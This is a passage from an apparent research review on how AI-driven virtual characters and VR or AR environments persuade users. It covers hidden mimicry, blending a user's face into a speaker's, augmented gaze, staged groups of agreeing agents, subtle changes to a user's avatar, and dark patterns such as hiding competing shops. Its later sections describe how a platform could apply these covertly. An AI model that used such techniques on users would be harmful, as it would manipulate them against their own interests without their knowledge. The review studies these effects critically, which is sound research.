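The text chatbot did no better than having no conversation, although text chatbots have changed opinions and purchases in many other experiments. This is probably because Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn limited what it could say. It kept its turns short, could bring up the refill comparison only once, and otherwise gave figures only if people asked. The characters therefore beat a chatbot that did not use the main strength of text, the amount of information it can deliver.

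The choices were also hypothetical, and the product with less packaging cost nothing extra. Even people who had no conversation raised their scores by 0.57, so repeating the task made a difference. The characters had less effect on measures that involved more than picking a product. None of them increased people's willingness to share climate information, their support for climate policies, or the share of a study bonus they said they would give to a climate cause. Only the whale improved general attitudes to green consumption compared with no conversation.

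### What was left after two months

Half of the original sample, 287 people, returned for the follow-up two months later. Among them, only the group that had talked with the whale still scored significantly higher than the group that had no conversation. Because half the sample was missing, this result does not prove that the effect of one conversation lasts two months.

This result does not show that the whale worked better than the other characters. Its advantage over their average was 0.33 choices (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.66), and a joint test of all four characters found no significant difference. With about 50 people left in each group, the study could easily have missed lasting effects of the others. The Thunberg character's advantage of 0.45 fell just short of significance even before the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

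Participants could also talk to their assigned character between the two main sessions. A technical fault spoiled many records of this extra session, so the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of the first conversation. Among returning participants in the whale's group, the average score rose from 2.86 after the first session to 3.24 at the start of the follow-up. The extra session or further practice at the task probably helped, since a fading effect would not produce a rise.

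The effect also cannot be attributed to the whale's image alone, because the whale spoke in the first person about its warming home, while the unnamed woman had no such story. In the first session, 22 of the 97 people who talked with the whale mentioned affected animals or ecosystems in their feedback, compared with one person across the other groups. A text chatbot that told the same story might have had some of the same effect.

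### Voice, face or talking aloud

The unnamed woman differed from the chatbot in three ways at once, because participants saw a face, heard a voice, and spoke instead of typing. The software also differed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the chatbot's replies, while a separate speech platform ran the spoken conversations.

A voice can persuade without a face. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that, among 24 people who exchanged spoken messages and could also read a transcript, language models changed opinions more than unrelated conversations did. In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) had people talk for about seven minutes with an AI version of their older self, presented as either text, a voice or an animated face that spoke. The three versions had similar effects on the main outcomes, according to Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn's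 summary.

An experiment with a physical robot comes closer to testing the body alone. In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (Darwesh, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 60 people read about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman in financial trouble, and then discussed volunteering for her fundraiser. Half talked with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and half with a laptop chatbot that also spoke its replies. GPT-4o wrote the words for both. People offered an average of 3.7 hours after talking with the robot and 3.8 after talking with the chatbot, and they rated the two about equally for social presence and trust. The results show no sign that a body helped, but the groups were too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about two hours.

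Hackenburg and colleagues cite large studies in which political videos persuaded only slightly better than text. Unlike a video, a character can respond to the user, so it might persuade better, but the large advantage in the shopping experiment still looks unusual.

### How to isolate the body in VR

To isolate the effect of a body, an experiment would give all participants the same headset and virtual room, and a spoken conversation with the same language model. In one group, the voice would come from a loudspeaker on the virtual table. In another, a motionless character would sit behind the table, and in a third, the character would move its lips, look at the user and gesture. The instructions, voice and reply delay would be identical across groups. Wei and colleagues deliberately left a character out of their VR experiment because people tend to attribute social qualities to characters.

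The difference in persuasion between the moving character and the loudspeaker would measure what the body adds. The motionless character would show how much of that difference comes from appearance alone. If people knew that software was in control, the threshold model would predict a clear gain from movement, while a gain from just seeing a face would fit the media equation better.

A fourth group could read the replies on a panel in the virtual room. The researchers would have to either limit those replies to the length of a spoken turn, to measure what the voice adds, or leave their length unrestricted, to test which product persuades better in practice. Without a limit, text might well be more persuasive.

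The outcome should involve participants giving something up, such as part of a bonus. If a body adds about 0.3 standard deviations, as the older research on faces suggests, the experiment would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For an effect of 0.2, it would need about 390 per group.

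## Mimicry, resemblance, gaze and group pressure

Unlike a disembodied voice, a virtual character recommending a coat can tilt its head when the customer does, look the customer in the eye and resemble the customer. Software can adjust all of this for each user. In a shared virtual world, each headset draws its own picture of the room, so two people listening to the same speaker may see different versions of that speaker.

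Bailenson, Beall and colleagues (2004) named this possibility in the title of their paper, *Transformed Social Interaction*. Their main example is a leader who wants to win over several people in a virtual meeting. To each listener, the leader's face could include some of the listener's own features, the leader's head could move with the listener's, and the leader could seem to look at nobody else. The leader could see notes floating above people's heads, such as a reminder that one of them "doesn't respond well to prolonged mutual gaze". The leader could also study one person closely while the avatar appeared to look at its shoes.

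The 2004 paper estimated that convincing automatic behaviour might be many years away, so it suggested hiring hidden assistants who would each supply the leader's gestures for one listener. An agent run by a language model doesn't need the assistants, and it has no real face or movements to disguise, so its operator decides what each user will see.

The paper warned that these techniques might be most useful to people who want to change someone's attitude, and that users who expected them might stop trusting anyone they met in a virtual world. Experiments have since tested several of the techniques, with very uneven results.

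### Copying the listener's movements

People in conversation often copy each other's posture and gestures without noticing, which psychologists call the chameleon effect. Some experiments have found that people like a stranger more if the stranger subtly copies them. In *Digital chameleons* (2005), Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee of Stanford University tested whether copying has the same effect when software does it.

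Jarrett (2005) reports in *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too* that 69 students put on a headset and listened to an agent, visible from the shoulders up, argue for a campus security policy for 195 seconds. The agent repeated the student's own head movements four seconds later for half of them, and replayed another student's head movements for the rest. The agent was more persuasive when it copied the listener, and students rated it more favourably. *When computers mimic us, we love what we hear* (2005) adds that the students knew the agent was not human, and that those it copied kept it in view, while some of the others turned away at times.

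Eight students noticed the copying, and Bailenson and Yee left them out of the analysis. Only students in the mimicked half could notice it, so all eight came from that group, and they made up nearly a quarter of it if the halves were equal. If people who notice are harder to persuade, removing them would make the copying look more effective than it was.

In the comparison group, the character's movements are borrowed from a different listener and have no connection with what is happening in the room. *Human, Chameleon or Nodding Dog?* compares an agent that moves this way to a nodding dog (Zhang and Healey, 2018). Badly timed nods might therefore distract people and account for part of the difference in persuasion, and a character with well-timed movements of its own might do as well as one that copies.

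Later experiments have not consistently reproduced the benefits of virtual mimicry, and Gomez and colleagues cite Hale and Hamilton's 2016 work as evidence of this. Hale and Hamilton ran two experiments in which people and virtual characters took turns describing photographs. Some characters copied the participant's head and torso movements, and others followed recorded movements. In the first experiment, which analysed data from 50 people, participants felt more rapport with the characters that copied them. But the evidence for this was weak, and the copying made no significant difference to trust, how similar the character seemed or how smoothly the conversation went.

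Hale and Hamilton registered the method and analysis of their second experiment in advance, so they could not pick the most flattering result afterwards. Forty people each met four characters, two of which copied them with a three-second delay. Copying had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust. Participants also walked through a virtual maze in which the characters offered advice, and they took advice from the characters that copied them no more often than from the others. Taking advice is a closer measure of persuasion than a rapport rating. The experiment had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the first experiment's effect on rapport, but it could have missed a small one.

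Other studies have had more favourable results. In *Nonverbal Communication in Virtual Reality*, Aburumman, Gillies and colleagues gave a virtual character copied nods and fast nods, and found that naturalistic nodding had a positive effect. Visconti, Calandra and Lamberti report that artificially copying facial expressions improved key aspects of social interaction in social VR. These findings concern how an encounter feels, which may or may not affect whether somebody accepts an argument.

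### When the agent can also listen

The agent in the 2005 experiment gave a speech, so only its movements showed that it was responding to the student. An agent run by a language model can also respond in what it says. The Drexel University team compared wording and mimicry using its virtual counsellor. Twenty people each had four short conversations with the counsellor, one for each combination of warm or businesslike wording with or without mimicry. When mimicry was on, the counsellor's face and posture followed the user's after two to four seconds.

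| Counsellor | Average empathy rating | Average rating for seeming human |
|---|---|---|
| Businesslike, no copying | 42.00 | 6.95 |
| Businesslike, copying | 46.75 | 8.40 |
| Warm, no copying | 50.90 | 7.60 |
| Warm, copying | 51.70 | 8.85 |

Warm wording raised the empathy rating by an average of 6.9 points, which was statistically significant (p = 0.013). Copying raised it by 2.8 points, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.273). Copying may have made the counsellor seem more human, but that result fell just short of significance (p = 0.052). One participant said the warm version appealed to them because it "used specific words I used", which is also a kind of mimicry.

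The experiment doesn't rule out that copying increased empathy as much as the wording did. The 95% confidence interval for copying's effect on empathy, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about −2.4 to +7.9 points. Some participants also hardly smiled, slouched or tilted their heads, which left the counsellor little to copy.

Gomez and colleagues compared ratings with how long the counsellor spent copying. Among women, more copying went with higher empathy ratings, while among men there was no clear link. The result for women rests on 16 conversations with eight people, and causation may run the other way, because someone who enjoys a conversation will probably smile more and so give the counsellor more to copy.

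The Drexel team did not measure persuasion, and people may find a counsellor caring but still ignore its advice. The study suggests that an operator who wants an agent to seem attentive should start with what the agent says, which requires no face tracking.

### A candidate with the voter's face

People tend to like those who resemble them, and software can create that resemblance on demand. Bailenson's *Transformed Social Interaction in Collaborative Virtual Environments* describes experiments in which undergraduates judged a photograph of an unfamiliar political candidate. For some students, the researchers had blended the student's own face into the candidate's. Under a variety of conditions, these students were more likely to vote for the candidate.

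The group then tried the method on a larger scale in *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence* (Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2008), making tailored pictures for more than 1,000 American voters in three experiments. One used the 2004 presidential candidates, George W. Bush and John Kerry. Another used Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, who ran for governor of Florida in 2006, and the last used possible 2008 presidential candidates, some well known and some not. The voters didn't realise that the pictures contained their own faces.

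Resemblance influenced some voters' preferences in all three experiments. Independents and weaker party supporters responded to the blended pictures of Bush and Kerry, but strong supporters did not. Among the possible candidates for 2008, party and policy mattered more than resemblance, which helped mainly the less familiar politicians. Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them*, a commentary on the paper, presents the results as evidence that the influence of appearance in elections has important limits.

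Those limits might matter less for a virtual financial adviser. The adviser is a stranger, usually without a party or a public record, and the customer may have no firm opinion about pensions. But the experiments used still photographs of politicians. A customer who talks with an adviser for ten minutes learns much more about it than its face reveals, so the face may soon stop mattering.

Work in VR gives only indirect support. The 2004 paper on transformed social interaction cites experiments in which people stood closer to virtual figures that looked like them, found them more likeable and were more willing to do embarrassing things in front of them, but none of these effects is persuasion. Other kinds of similarity don't reliably help. In Lim and colleagues' study, matching a health coach's gender to the user's brought no benefit. The election results are consistent across three races,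 but they come from one research group, and extending them to VR would require a test with talking agents in a headset.

Blending also needs a picture of the user, but a profile photograph or lifelike avatar would be enough. This is one reason some proposed rules would stop operators from copying a user's features.

### Looking at everyone at once

A speaker in a real room who looks at one listener 70% of the time has at most 30% left for everyone else. In a virtual room, software can turn the speaker's head towards each listener in that listener's own view, so everyone sees the speaker looking at them the whole time. Researchers call this augmented gaze.

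In *Non-Zero-Sum Gaze in Immersive Virtual Environments*, Beall, Bailenson and colleagues tested the effects of a speaker's gaze on 27 pairs of listeners. Each pair sat in a virtual conference room with an experimenter who read them two persuasive passages. In a third of the groups, the experimenter's avatar moved naturally. In another third, each listener saw the avatar looking at them constantly, and in the rest it never looked at either of them. The experimenters did not know which version the listeners saw.

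No one noticed the manipulation. Listeners who received constant gaze even estimated afterwards that the experimenter had looked at the other listener part of the time, though they had never seen this happen. The gaze did affect where they looked, as the gap between how much they looked at the experimenter and at each other was widest in this group. But the researchers found no clear pattern in how far people were persuaded or how much they remembered. With 18 people per version, only a large effect would have been likely to show up.

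In *Transformed social interaction, augmented gaze, and social influence in immersive virtual environments*, Bailenson, Beall and colleagues (2005) again had a presenter read a persuasive passage to two listeners. They found an effect only in women, who agreed with the passage more under augmented gaze than under other kinds of gaze. This result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because dividing participants into subgroups makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance.

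Later summaries have made this evidence look stronger than it is. In a book chapter, Bailenson combines three projects, including the experiment with 54 people, and concludes that presenters who used augmented gaze were more persuasive. As originally reported, that experiment showed no such pattern.

More eye contact may not always make a speaker more persuasive. In a 2013 experiment outside VR, people watched videos of speakers giving their views on controversial political issues. Viewers who looked more at the speaker's eyes moved less towards the speaker's position. This was a correlation, and people may have looked more at the eyes of speakers they disagreed with. Still, augmented gaze mainly seems to make listeners look back, which doesn't mean they agree.

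### Outnumbered by agents

An operator can also surround a user with characters who all agree. In Solomon Asch's classic experiment on group pressure in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after hearing several people who worked for Asch give the same wrong answer. About a third of the participants' answers moved towards the majority's.

Kyrlitsias, Michael-Grigoriou and colleagues (2020), in *Social Conformity in Immersive Virtual Environments*, repeated this in a headset with four virtual agents and 38 participants. The agents and the participant first gave their names, ages and occupations. The lines then appeared for five seconds at a time, and the agents answered one after another before the participant. Six of the main problems were shown twice, once with the agents all answering correctly and once with them all giving the same wrong answer, so the two sets were equally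 difficult.

Participants made significantly more mistakes on the problems that the agents got wrong. Kyrlitsias and colleagues classed 63% of participants as having conformed to some extent, although the typical participant made only one extra mistake in six. In an earlier VR experiment by the same laboratory, 4 of 52 people conformed, and in one before that, the agents slowed people's answers without changing them.

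The 2020 version had a harder task, less anonymity and a better headset, so it can't show which of these caused the different result. Difficulty is the most likely explanation. Kyrlitsias and colleagues also review experiments in which people saw agents on ordinary screens, where people also conformed more when the right answer was unclear. In one of these experiments, making the agents look more human had no effect.

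The 2020 experiment also varied gaze. For about half of the participants, the agents turned to look at whoever was answering, and for the others they stared straight ahead. Participants whose agents made eye contact felt more social presence and felt less sure of their own answers, but they did not conform more. This result fits poorly with the threshold model, which predicts that more lifelike behaviour gives software more social influence, though nobody asked participants whether they thought software controlled the agents.

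The distinction between normative and informational influence may explain the result. Normative influence is going along with a group to fit in, while informational influence is going along because the group is probably right. Someone who is unsure about a line they saw for five seconds has good reason to listen to four others who all agree. If participants used the agents as a source of information in this way, eye contact would add little. Kyrlitsias and colleagues suspect that eye contact might matter more for moral questions, where people have less reason to treat a computer as reliable.

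### A companion who gives in

Rosenberg's coffeehouse couple influence the user by posing as fellow customers. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested a related idea with 480 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. The study used a text chat, with no headset, voices or bodies.

One AI agent tried to persuade the participant to eat more regular or more balanced meals. In three of the four groups, it also tried to persuade a second agent, called Yuu. Yuu raised doubts at first. In two of these groups Yuu changed its mind in the third of five turns, and in the other it resisted to the end. Some participants also had a friendly chat with Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning before the persuader joined.

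People who had chatted with Yuu and then saw it give in changed their attitudes by 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, than people who had chatted with Yuu and saw it hold out. The paper's title is based on this result. But they changed only about 0.27 points more than people who faced the persuader alone, and that difference was not statistically significant. People who saw Yuu give in without having had the friendly chat changed slightly less than those who faced the persuader alone, but this difference was not significant either.

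The clearest effect of a companion was to reduce persuasion. People changed their attitudes significantly less when Yuu held out than when they were alone with the persuader. Participants also rated how far they accepted the persuader's argument at each turn, and these ratings rose sharply when Yuu gave in. But in the first turns, while Yuu was still objecting, the ratings had been lower than among people without a companion, so some of the rise was probably just the effect of Yuu's objections ending.

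The procedure may also have made Yuu's change of heart more noticeable than it would normally be, because participants practised before the chat by judging from sample conversations whether an agent had accepted an argument. The attitude measure compared how people ate before the chat with how they said they would like to eat afterwards, so it can't show whether anyone changed what they ate.

Group pressure has the strongest evidence of the four cues in this section, provided people are unsure of the answer. Several laboratories have found conformity, on screens and in a headset. Facial resemblance has worked repeatedly in photographs, while the persuasive effects of mimicry and augmented gaze have not been reliable. A company that staged a crowd in its virtual shop would probably gain most with customers who know little about the product, and a sceptic in the crowd could reduce its sales.

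### Whether noticing spoils the effect

People are bad at noticing that software is copying them. In a pilot study that Bailenson and colleagues reported in 2004, 41 students each sat in a virtual room with two figures, one controlled by another student and one that copied the participant's head movements after a delay. The researchers told the students about the copying and asked them to pick out the human. The students were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and delays of more than a second made the task harder.

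*Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008) later found that people did even worse in a very simple version of this game when a computer agent copied their movements. They picked out the human less often than they would have by guessing, apparently because they took their own copied movements as a sign that the agent was human.

Whether people notice that an agent is copying them depends on how it copies. When a user tilts left, an agent facing them can tilt to its own right, like a reflection, or to its own left. In the 2008 paper, people noticed the mirrored version more often. But in *The Reverse-Chameleon Effect*, people who talked with a virtual human in VR rated the interaction highest when it mirrored them, lower when it didn't copy them, and lowest when it moved to its own left as they moved to theirs. People may therefore prefer the kind of mimicry they are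 more likely to notice.

The delay before copying also affects whether people notice it. In Hale and Hamilton's first experiment, 11 of 36 people noticed the copying when it came after one second, compared with one of 26 when it came after three seconds. The delay made no significant difference to rapport, so this evidence suggests that an operator could use the longer delay to hide the copying without losing rapport.

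These studies provide little evidence on whether noticing mimicry makes it less persuasive, because Bailenson and Yee removed the students who noticed it before comparing the groups, and Hale and Hamilton did the same in both of their experiments. A better experiment would tell a random half of the participants about the copying in advance and keep everyone in the analysis. For now there are only scattered remarks. For example, a Drexel participant found the counsellor's first head movement "a bit eerie" and "contrived", which is a complaint as much about clumsy animation as about copying.

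The experiments on augmented gaze and blended faces also leave the question open, since participants didn't notice either one. Group pressure seems to work even when people notice it. In the experiment with the four agents, the participants who conformed most were also the most likely to say afterwards that the others' answers had influenced theirs. They knew about the influence and followed the group anyway, perhaps because they thought it was more likely to be right.

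## How a user's own avatar changes behaviour

An operator can alter the listener's avatar as well as the speaker's. Users who see themselves as taller or more attractive in a virtual mirror may start to behave as they think such a person would. Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson named this the Proteus effect in 2007, after a Greek god who could change shape. The effect involves no message, so it isn't persuasion in itself, but a seller could benefit if an avatar made a customer feel confident or small.

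### How a virtual body comes to feel like one's own

An experiment without computers illustrates body ownership. A volunteer hides one hand behind a screen and watches an experimenter stroke a rubber hand in time with strokes on the hidden one. Many people start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs, because the brain combines the matching sight and touch into a single experience.

VR can produce a similar illusion without touch, as long as the avatar moves when the user does. The avatar doesn't have to look like the user. Adults have accepted avatars of children, much older people and people with a different skin colour as their own bodies.

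### Attractive faces and extra height

In Yee and Bailenson's first experiment, 32 students put on a headset and saw themselves in a virtual mirror with either an attractive or an unattractive face. They then met the avatar of a person who worked for the researchers and didn't know which face the student had, so the students' behaviour could not be a response to better treatment. Students with attractive faces stopped an average of 0.98 metres from the stranger, compared with 1.74 metres for the others. When asked to introduce themselves, they also revealed an average of 7.2 pieces of information, compared with 5.4 for the others.

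In the second experiment, 50 students each bargained with another person over imaginary sums of $100. The students' avatars were ten centimetres shorter than the other person's, the same height or ten centimetres taller, but the other person always saw two people of equal height. When the students proposed a split late in the game, those with tall avatars chose to keep about $61 and those with short avatars about $52. The other person then offered them only $25. Of the students with short avatars, 72% accepted, compared with 31% of those with avatars of equal height and 38% of those with tall avatars. Having a short avatar seems to have made students more likely to accept the low offer, while having a tall one did not make them more likely to refuse it. Each group had only 16 to 18 people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

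Later studies have also found effects of avatar height. Yee, Bailenson and Ducheneaut (2009), in *The proteus effect*, found that the height and attractiveness of characters in an online game predicted how well their players did, although keen players may also choose different characters. In their laboratory experiment, people who had used taller avatars later bargained harder face to face. Macey, Macey and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual empowerment*, report that virtual height affected how people thought about themselves and rated their own speeches.

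### Three explanations

Yee and Bailenson explained their results with self-perception theory, which holds that people partly work out what they are like by observing themselves, as an outsider would. On this account, a student who sees an attractive face in the mirror concludes "I am attractive" and so acts confidently.

Jorge Peña and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 2009. An avatar might just bring a stereotype to mind and make related thoughts and actions more likely, a process called priming. In their experiment, people whose avatars wore Ku Klux Klan robes wrote more aggressive stories than those whose avatars were dressed as doctors. If priming is enough to explain this, seeing a picture of the robes might have a similar effect.

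Yee and Bailenson answered with an experiment in which some people controlled an avatar and others only watched one. The avatar had a stronger effect on those who controlled it, which is hard to explain if it influences people only as an image they see. A later proposal combines the two accounts, suggesting that the avatar first activates a stereotype and the user's connection to the avatar then makes that stereotype personal.

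The third explanation attributes the change mainly to body ownership, the feeling that the virtual body is one's own. In an experiment by Banakou and colleagues, adults in a small child's body overestimated the size of objects by almost twice as much as adults in a scaled-down adult body, and associated themselves more with childlike traits. When the virtual body did not move in time with their own, both the illusion of ownership and these differences disappeared. Yet other studies have found no clear link between how strongly people feel ownership and how much their behaviour changes. This disagreement is unsurprising, since *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis* (2023) found that research on body ownership lacks statistical power and standard methods.

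Martin Coesel, Biancardi and Buisine (2024), in *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, note that very few studies beyond the earliest have investigated why the effect occurs. The cause would matter to an operator trying to exploit the effect. If priming is the main cause, the operator could get much of the effect from the décor or from other characters. If users have to feel that the avatar is them, the operator needs an avatar they identify with, and a crude alteration might weaken that identification.

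### The average effect and the failed replications

Bailenson, DeVeaux and colleagues (2025), in *Five canonical findings from 30 years of psychological experimentation in virtual reality*, include the influence of avatars on behaviour among the field's most robust results. They cite a meta-analysis of 46 experiments that found an average correlation of 0.24 between the type of avatar and people's responses, equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. They also cite a newer meta-analysis in which the effect was stronger in immersive VR than on flat screens. Bailenson helped discover the effect, so this assessment is not independent, but the pooled results show a consistent pattern.

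The true average effect is probably smaller. Among the 46 experiments, smaller ones tended to find larger effects, which suggests that some small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the correlation to 0.18, or about 0.37 standard deviations. If half of all customers accept an offer overall, a difference of that size means roughly 57% accept with one avatar and 43% with its opposite. Detecting it reliably takes about 115 people per group, but the 46 experiments averaged only 84 people each, across all groups.

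Small samples may explain why results on exercise have been inconsistent, even within one research group. Martin Kocur and colleagues had found that athletic avatars lowered people's heart rates while they cycled. In *The Absence of Athletic Avatars’ Effects on Physiological and Perceptual Responses*, Kocur, Mayer and colleagues (2023) tried to repeat this with 32 people, who each cycled in front of a virtual mirror with an athletic avatar and with a non-athletic one. The avatar made no detectable difference to heart rate, to how hard the exercise felt or to how fast people imagined themselves cycling.

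In a rowing experiment, the group then found that muscular avatars had a physiological effect but no significant effect on how hard the rowing felt (Kocur, Noack and colleagues, 2024, *Physiological and Perceptual Effects of Avatars’ Muscularity while Rowing in Virtual Reality*). Kocur, Kloss and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Customized Avatars and the Proteus Effect*, let 24 people design some of the avatars they used. Athletic avatars lowered participants' heart rate while they held weights, but only when participants had designed the avatars themselves. This fits the idea that users have to identify with the avatar's body, but the result needs repeating because the study had only 24 people and several measures.

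A larger replication concerned drumming. Kilteni and colleagues had found in 2013 that light-skinned people drummed more energetically with a casually dressed, dark-skinned avatar than with a light-skinned one in a suit. *LUIDA* (2025) describes the replication, in which 158 users of Cluster, a social virtual world, took part with their own headsets. They drummed for four minutes with a transparent body, then for four more with one of the two avatars. A score for how varied their movements were rose significantly with the dark-skinned avatar, from 6.11 to 6.42. It also rose with the light-skinned one, from 6.19 to 6.36, but not significantly.

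The paper calls this a partial replication, which overstates the result. The two groups did not differ significantly while wearing their avatars, which is the comparison that tests whether appearance matters. The session with the avatar always came second, so practice could have produced some of the rise in both groups. The study also tracked only the head and hands, whereas the original study tracked more of the body.

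Newer work also raises the question of whether people follow the stereotype at all. In *Am I Still Me?*, Fiedler, Merz and colleagues (2026) gave people a photorealistic copy of themselves, a stranger's body of their own gender and one of the opposite gender. People moved measurably differently in a stranger's body than in their own copy. The researchers had expected the opposite-gender body to change behaviour most, but it made no more difference than the same-gender stranger's body. An unfamiliar body may therefore change how someone moves without making them follow the stereotype associated with it, at least in tasks that have nothing to do with gender.

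### Watching oneself from the outside

A virtual double is a character with the user's own face that the user watches instead of controlling. The candidates and agents in the previous section have only some of a listener's features, whereas the user recognises a double and can see it do things the user has never done.

Jesse Fox and Bailenson used doubles to encourage exercise in three experiments in 2009, with roughly 50 to 75 people each. In one, the double grew thinner while the participant exercised and fatter while the participant stood still. When people were then free to stop, those who had seen the double change did more voluntary exercise than those who had seen an unchanging double or no double. Changes to a stranger's body had less effect. In another experiment, people who watched their double run on a treadmill exercised more over the next day, by their own account, than people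 who watched it stand about or watched a stranger run.

A person's double can also be used in advertising. In experiments published in 2011, Sun Joo Ahn and Bailenson showed people images of themselves endorsing a fictitious soft-drink brand. People preferred brands endorsed by their own image to brands endorsed by a stranger, even though they knew they had never agreed to promote anything. An invented brand is an easy case because people have no experience of the drink to weigh against the image, and nobody had to spend money on it.

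Seeing an older version of themselves may change how people think about saving. Hershfield and colleagues (2011) had students look into a virtual mirror that showed either their present face or a digitally aged one, then divide an imaginary $1,000. Those who saw the older face put about $172 towards retirement, compared with $80 for the others. Pension companies and regulators might welcome this result, but a company could use the same technique to sell a poor pension.

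### False memories in children

People who watch a virtual double do something they never did might later remember doing it. Kathryn Segovia and Bailenson tested this in 2009 with 55 preschool and elementary-school children. The researchers told them about events that had never happened, such as swimming with whales. The children then either waited, imagined the event, watched another child do it in VR, or watched their own double do it. The researchers questioned the children before this stage, straight afterwards and about five days later, asking each time whether the event had really happened.

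Elementary-school children who watched their double formed significantly more false memories than those who waited, but so did those who only imagined the event. The experiment therefore doesn't show that VR causes more false memories than a child's imagination does. Preschool children were about equally likely to form false memories in every condition. The 55 children were divided by age and across four conditions, which left about seven in each subgroup, too few for a precise estimate. The experiment also doesn't show that adults would react the same way.

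Children have to cooperate to imagine an event, but a company can show a virtual double to any child wearing a headset. A theme park could show children their doubles enjoying rides the children had never been on. No one knows whether the resulting false memory would make them ask for a ticket.

### Therapy, training and prejudice

Many researchers study these effects to help people. *CyberSelf* (2026) summarises work by Osimo and colleagues in which people in a virtual copy of their own body described a problem, then switched to Sigmund Freud's body and answered themselves. The conversation reduced their negative feelings. The paper also describes a method for learning interpersonal skills by imitating a double, and reports that meeting one's double can provoke mixed reactions. *Shape of You* (2026) cites a study in which people exercised better when a virtual trainer had their own face.

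Evidence on whether avatars can reduce racial prejudice is mixed. A summary by UWE Bristol describes an experiment in which light-skinned women in Spain received either dark-skinned or light-skinned avatars. Those with dark-skinned avatars afterwards showed less implicit racial bias, which psychologists measure by how quickly people pair faces with good or bad words. But in an earlier experiment by Groom, Bailenson and Nass, people who wore a Black avatar in a virtual job interview showed more implicit bias than people who wore a white one.

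Tassinari, Aulbach and Jasinskaja-Lahti (2022), in *The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction*, reviewed 64 studies in which people in VR either took on the body of someone from another group or met such a person. They concluded that VR can improve attitudes between groups but can also worsen them under some conditions. They also mention a test, done outside VR, of nine ways to reduce implicit bias. All nine worked immediately, but none still worked several hours to several days later.

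The Proteus effect is itself a reason to expect such mixed results. If people act out what they associate with a body, giving them a body from a stigmatised group may activate the stereotype that the exercise is meant to weaken. Kocur and colleagues (2023) cite a study of an on-screen game in which people played more aggressively with dark-skinned avatars than with light-skinned ones.

Avatars can also affect how people see themselves. *The embodiment of sexualized virtual selves* describes an experiment in which 86 women entered VR with sexualised or non-sexualised avatars that had either the woman's own face or a stranger's. Women with sexualised avatars reported more thoughts about their bodies. A platform that offers women mainly sexualised avatars might have this effect even if no one intended it.

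### What a platform could do with the mirror

A platform controls how users see their own avatars, and the bargaining experiment shows one way to abuse that control. A car dealer's platform could make customers ten centimetres shorter in their own view only, without a human dealer noticing or an AI dealer needing to be told. A fitness company could give users a fitter body during a free trial and return them to their ordinary one when it ended. With a few photographs, an advertiser could generate a lookalike of the user that already owned the product.

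Users would often have some defence. Many choose their avatars and would notice a change, and a customer given an unfamiliar one may not identify with it. The most effective approach may therefore be to alter an avatar that the user has designed and grown attached to, but too slightly to attract attention. The experiments above mostly compared very different bodies, so they don't show whether a slight alteration would affect behaviour.

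A seller would probably have to make the sale while the customer was still using the avatar. In one VR study, people who had used an elderly avatar walked more slowly down a real corridor afterwards, but the effect faded before they reached the end. Only five of the 46 experiments in the meta-analysis measured behaviour after people had left their avatars.

No published experiment appears to have let an AI system choose or alter a user's avatar to change what the user does. The closest is the *Future You* study, which used AI versions of people's older selves, but these were meant to help them. An AI system that adjusted avatars would have trouble learning what worked on a particular person, because an effect that takes more than 200 people to detect would be almost undetectable in one user's behaviour. The system would have to learn from thousands of users and apply the average result to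 everyone.

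## How altered surroundings steer choices

A platform can also change the surroundings of a user's avatar instead of the avatar itself. Supermarkets do something similar when they put sweets next to the till. Moving a real shelf takes time and affects every customer, but software can move a virtual shelf instantly and for only one customer. The change doesn't require any words, so the customer may not notice an attempt at influence.

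The Future of Privacy Forum's *Manipulative and Deceptive Design* points out that every interface steers people to some extent, and that people still disagree about when this becomes unacceptable. Deceptive design, also known as dark patterns, is interface design that steers users against their own interests. For example, a virtual shop would be deceptive if it hid the free delivery option behind a pillar, but not if it put umbrellas by the door when it rains.

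### Red tables and missing shops

Virtual surroundings can affect what people choose. *Digital Tools for the Promotion of Healthy and Sustainable Eating Behaviors*, a systematic review, describes a VR study in which red tables made people less likely to choose red meat (p = 0.038). In another, messages at the point of purchase in a virtual supermarket led to more environmentally friendly choices. In a third, images of the harm that plastic does to animals changed which meal people chose but not which packaging, even though the images were meant to influence the choice of packaging. Only the red tables worked without a message, and that result needs repeating because its p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

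A deceptive designer could place an "accept" button within easy reach and "decline" behind the user, or block the view of a shop with a virtual wall. AR can also hide real things, a technique called diminished reality. Researchers have used it to remove distracting vehicles and buildings from view. Meinhardt, Demharter and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios* that a company could use it to hide competing brands.

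Software can influence where people walk. In redirected walking, the headset alters the view so that users walk in a small circle while believing they are going straight, which lets a large virtual world fit into a small room. Tseng and colleagues, whose work Meinhardt and colleagues summarise, warn that an attacker could use the same technique to lead someone into danger. This attack is hypothetical. Hadan, Choong and colleagues (2025), in *Deceived by Immersion*, reviewed research on deceptive design in XR and found that most studies also dealt with hypothetical future problems.

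### How a virtual object joins a real place

VR users know that somebody designed everything they see, but AR wearers see virtual and real things side by side and have to tell them apart. Rosenberg uses the concept of distal attribution, which means perceiving a sensation as part of the outside world, to explain why this could be difficult.

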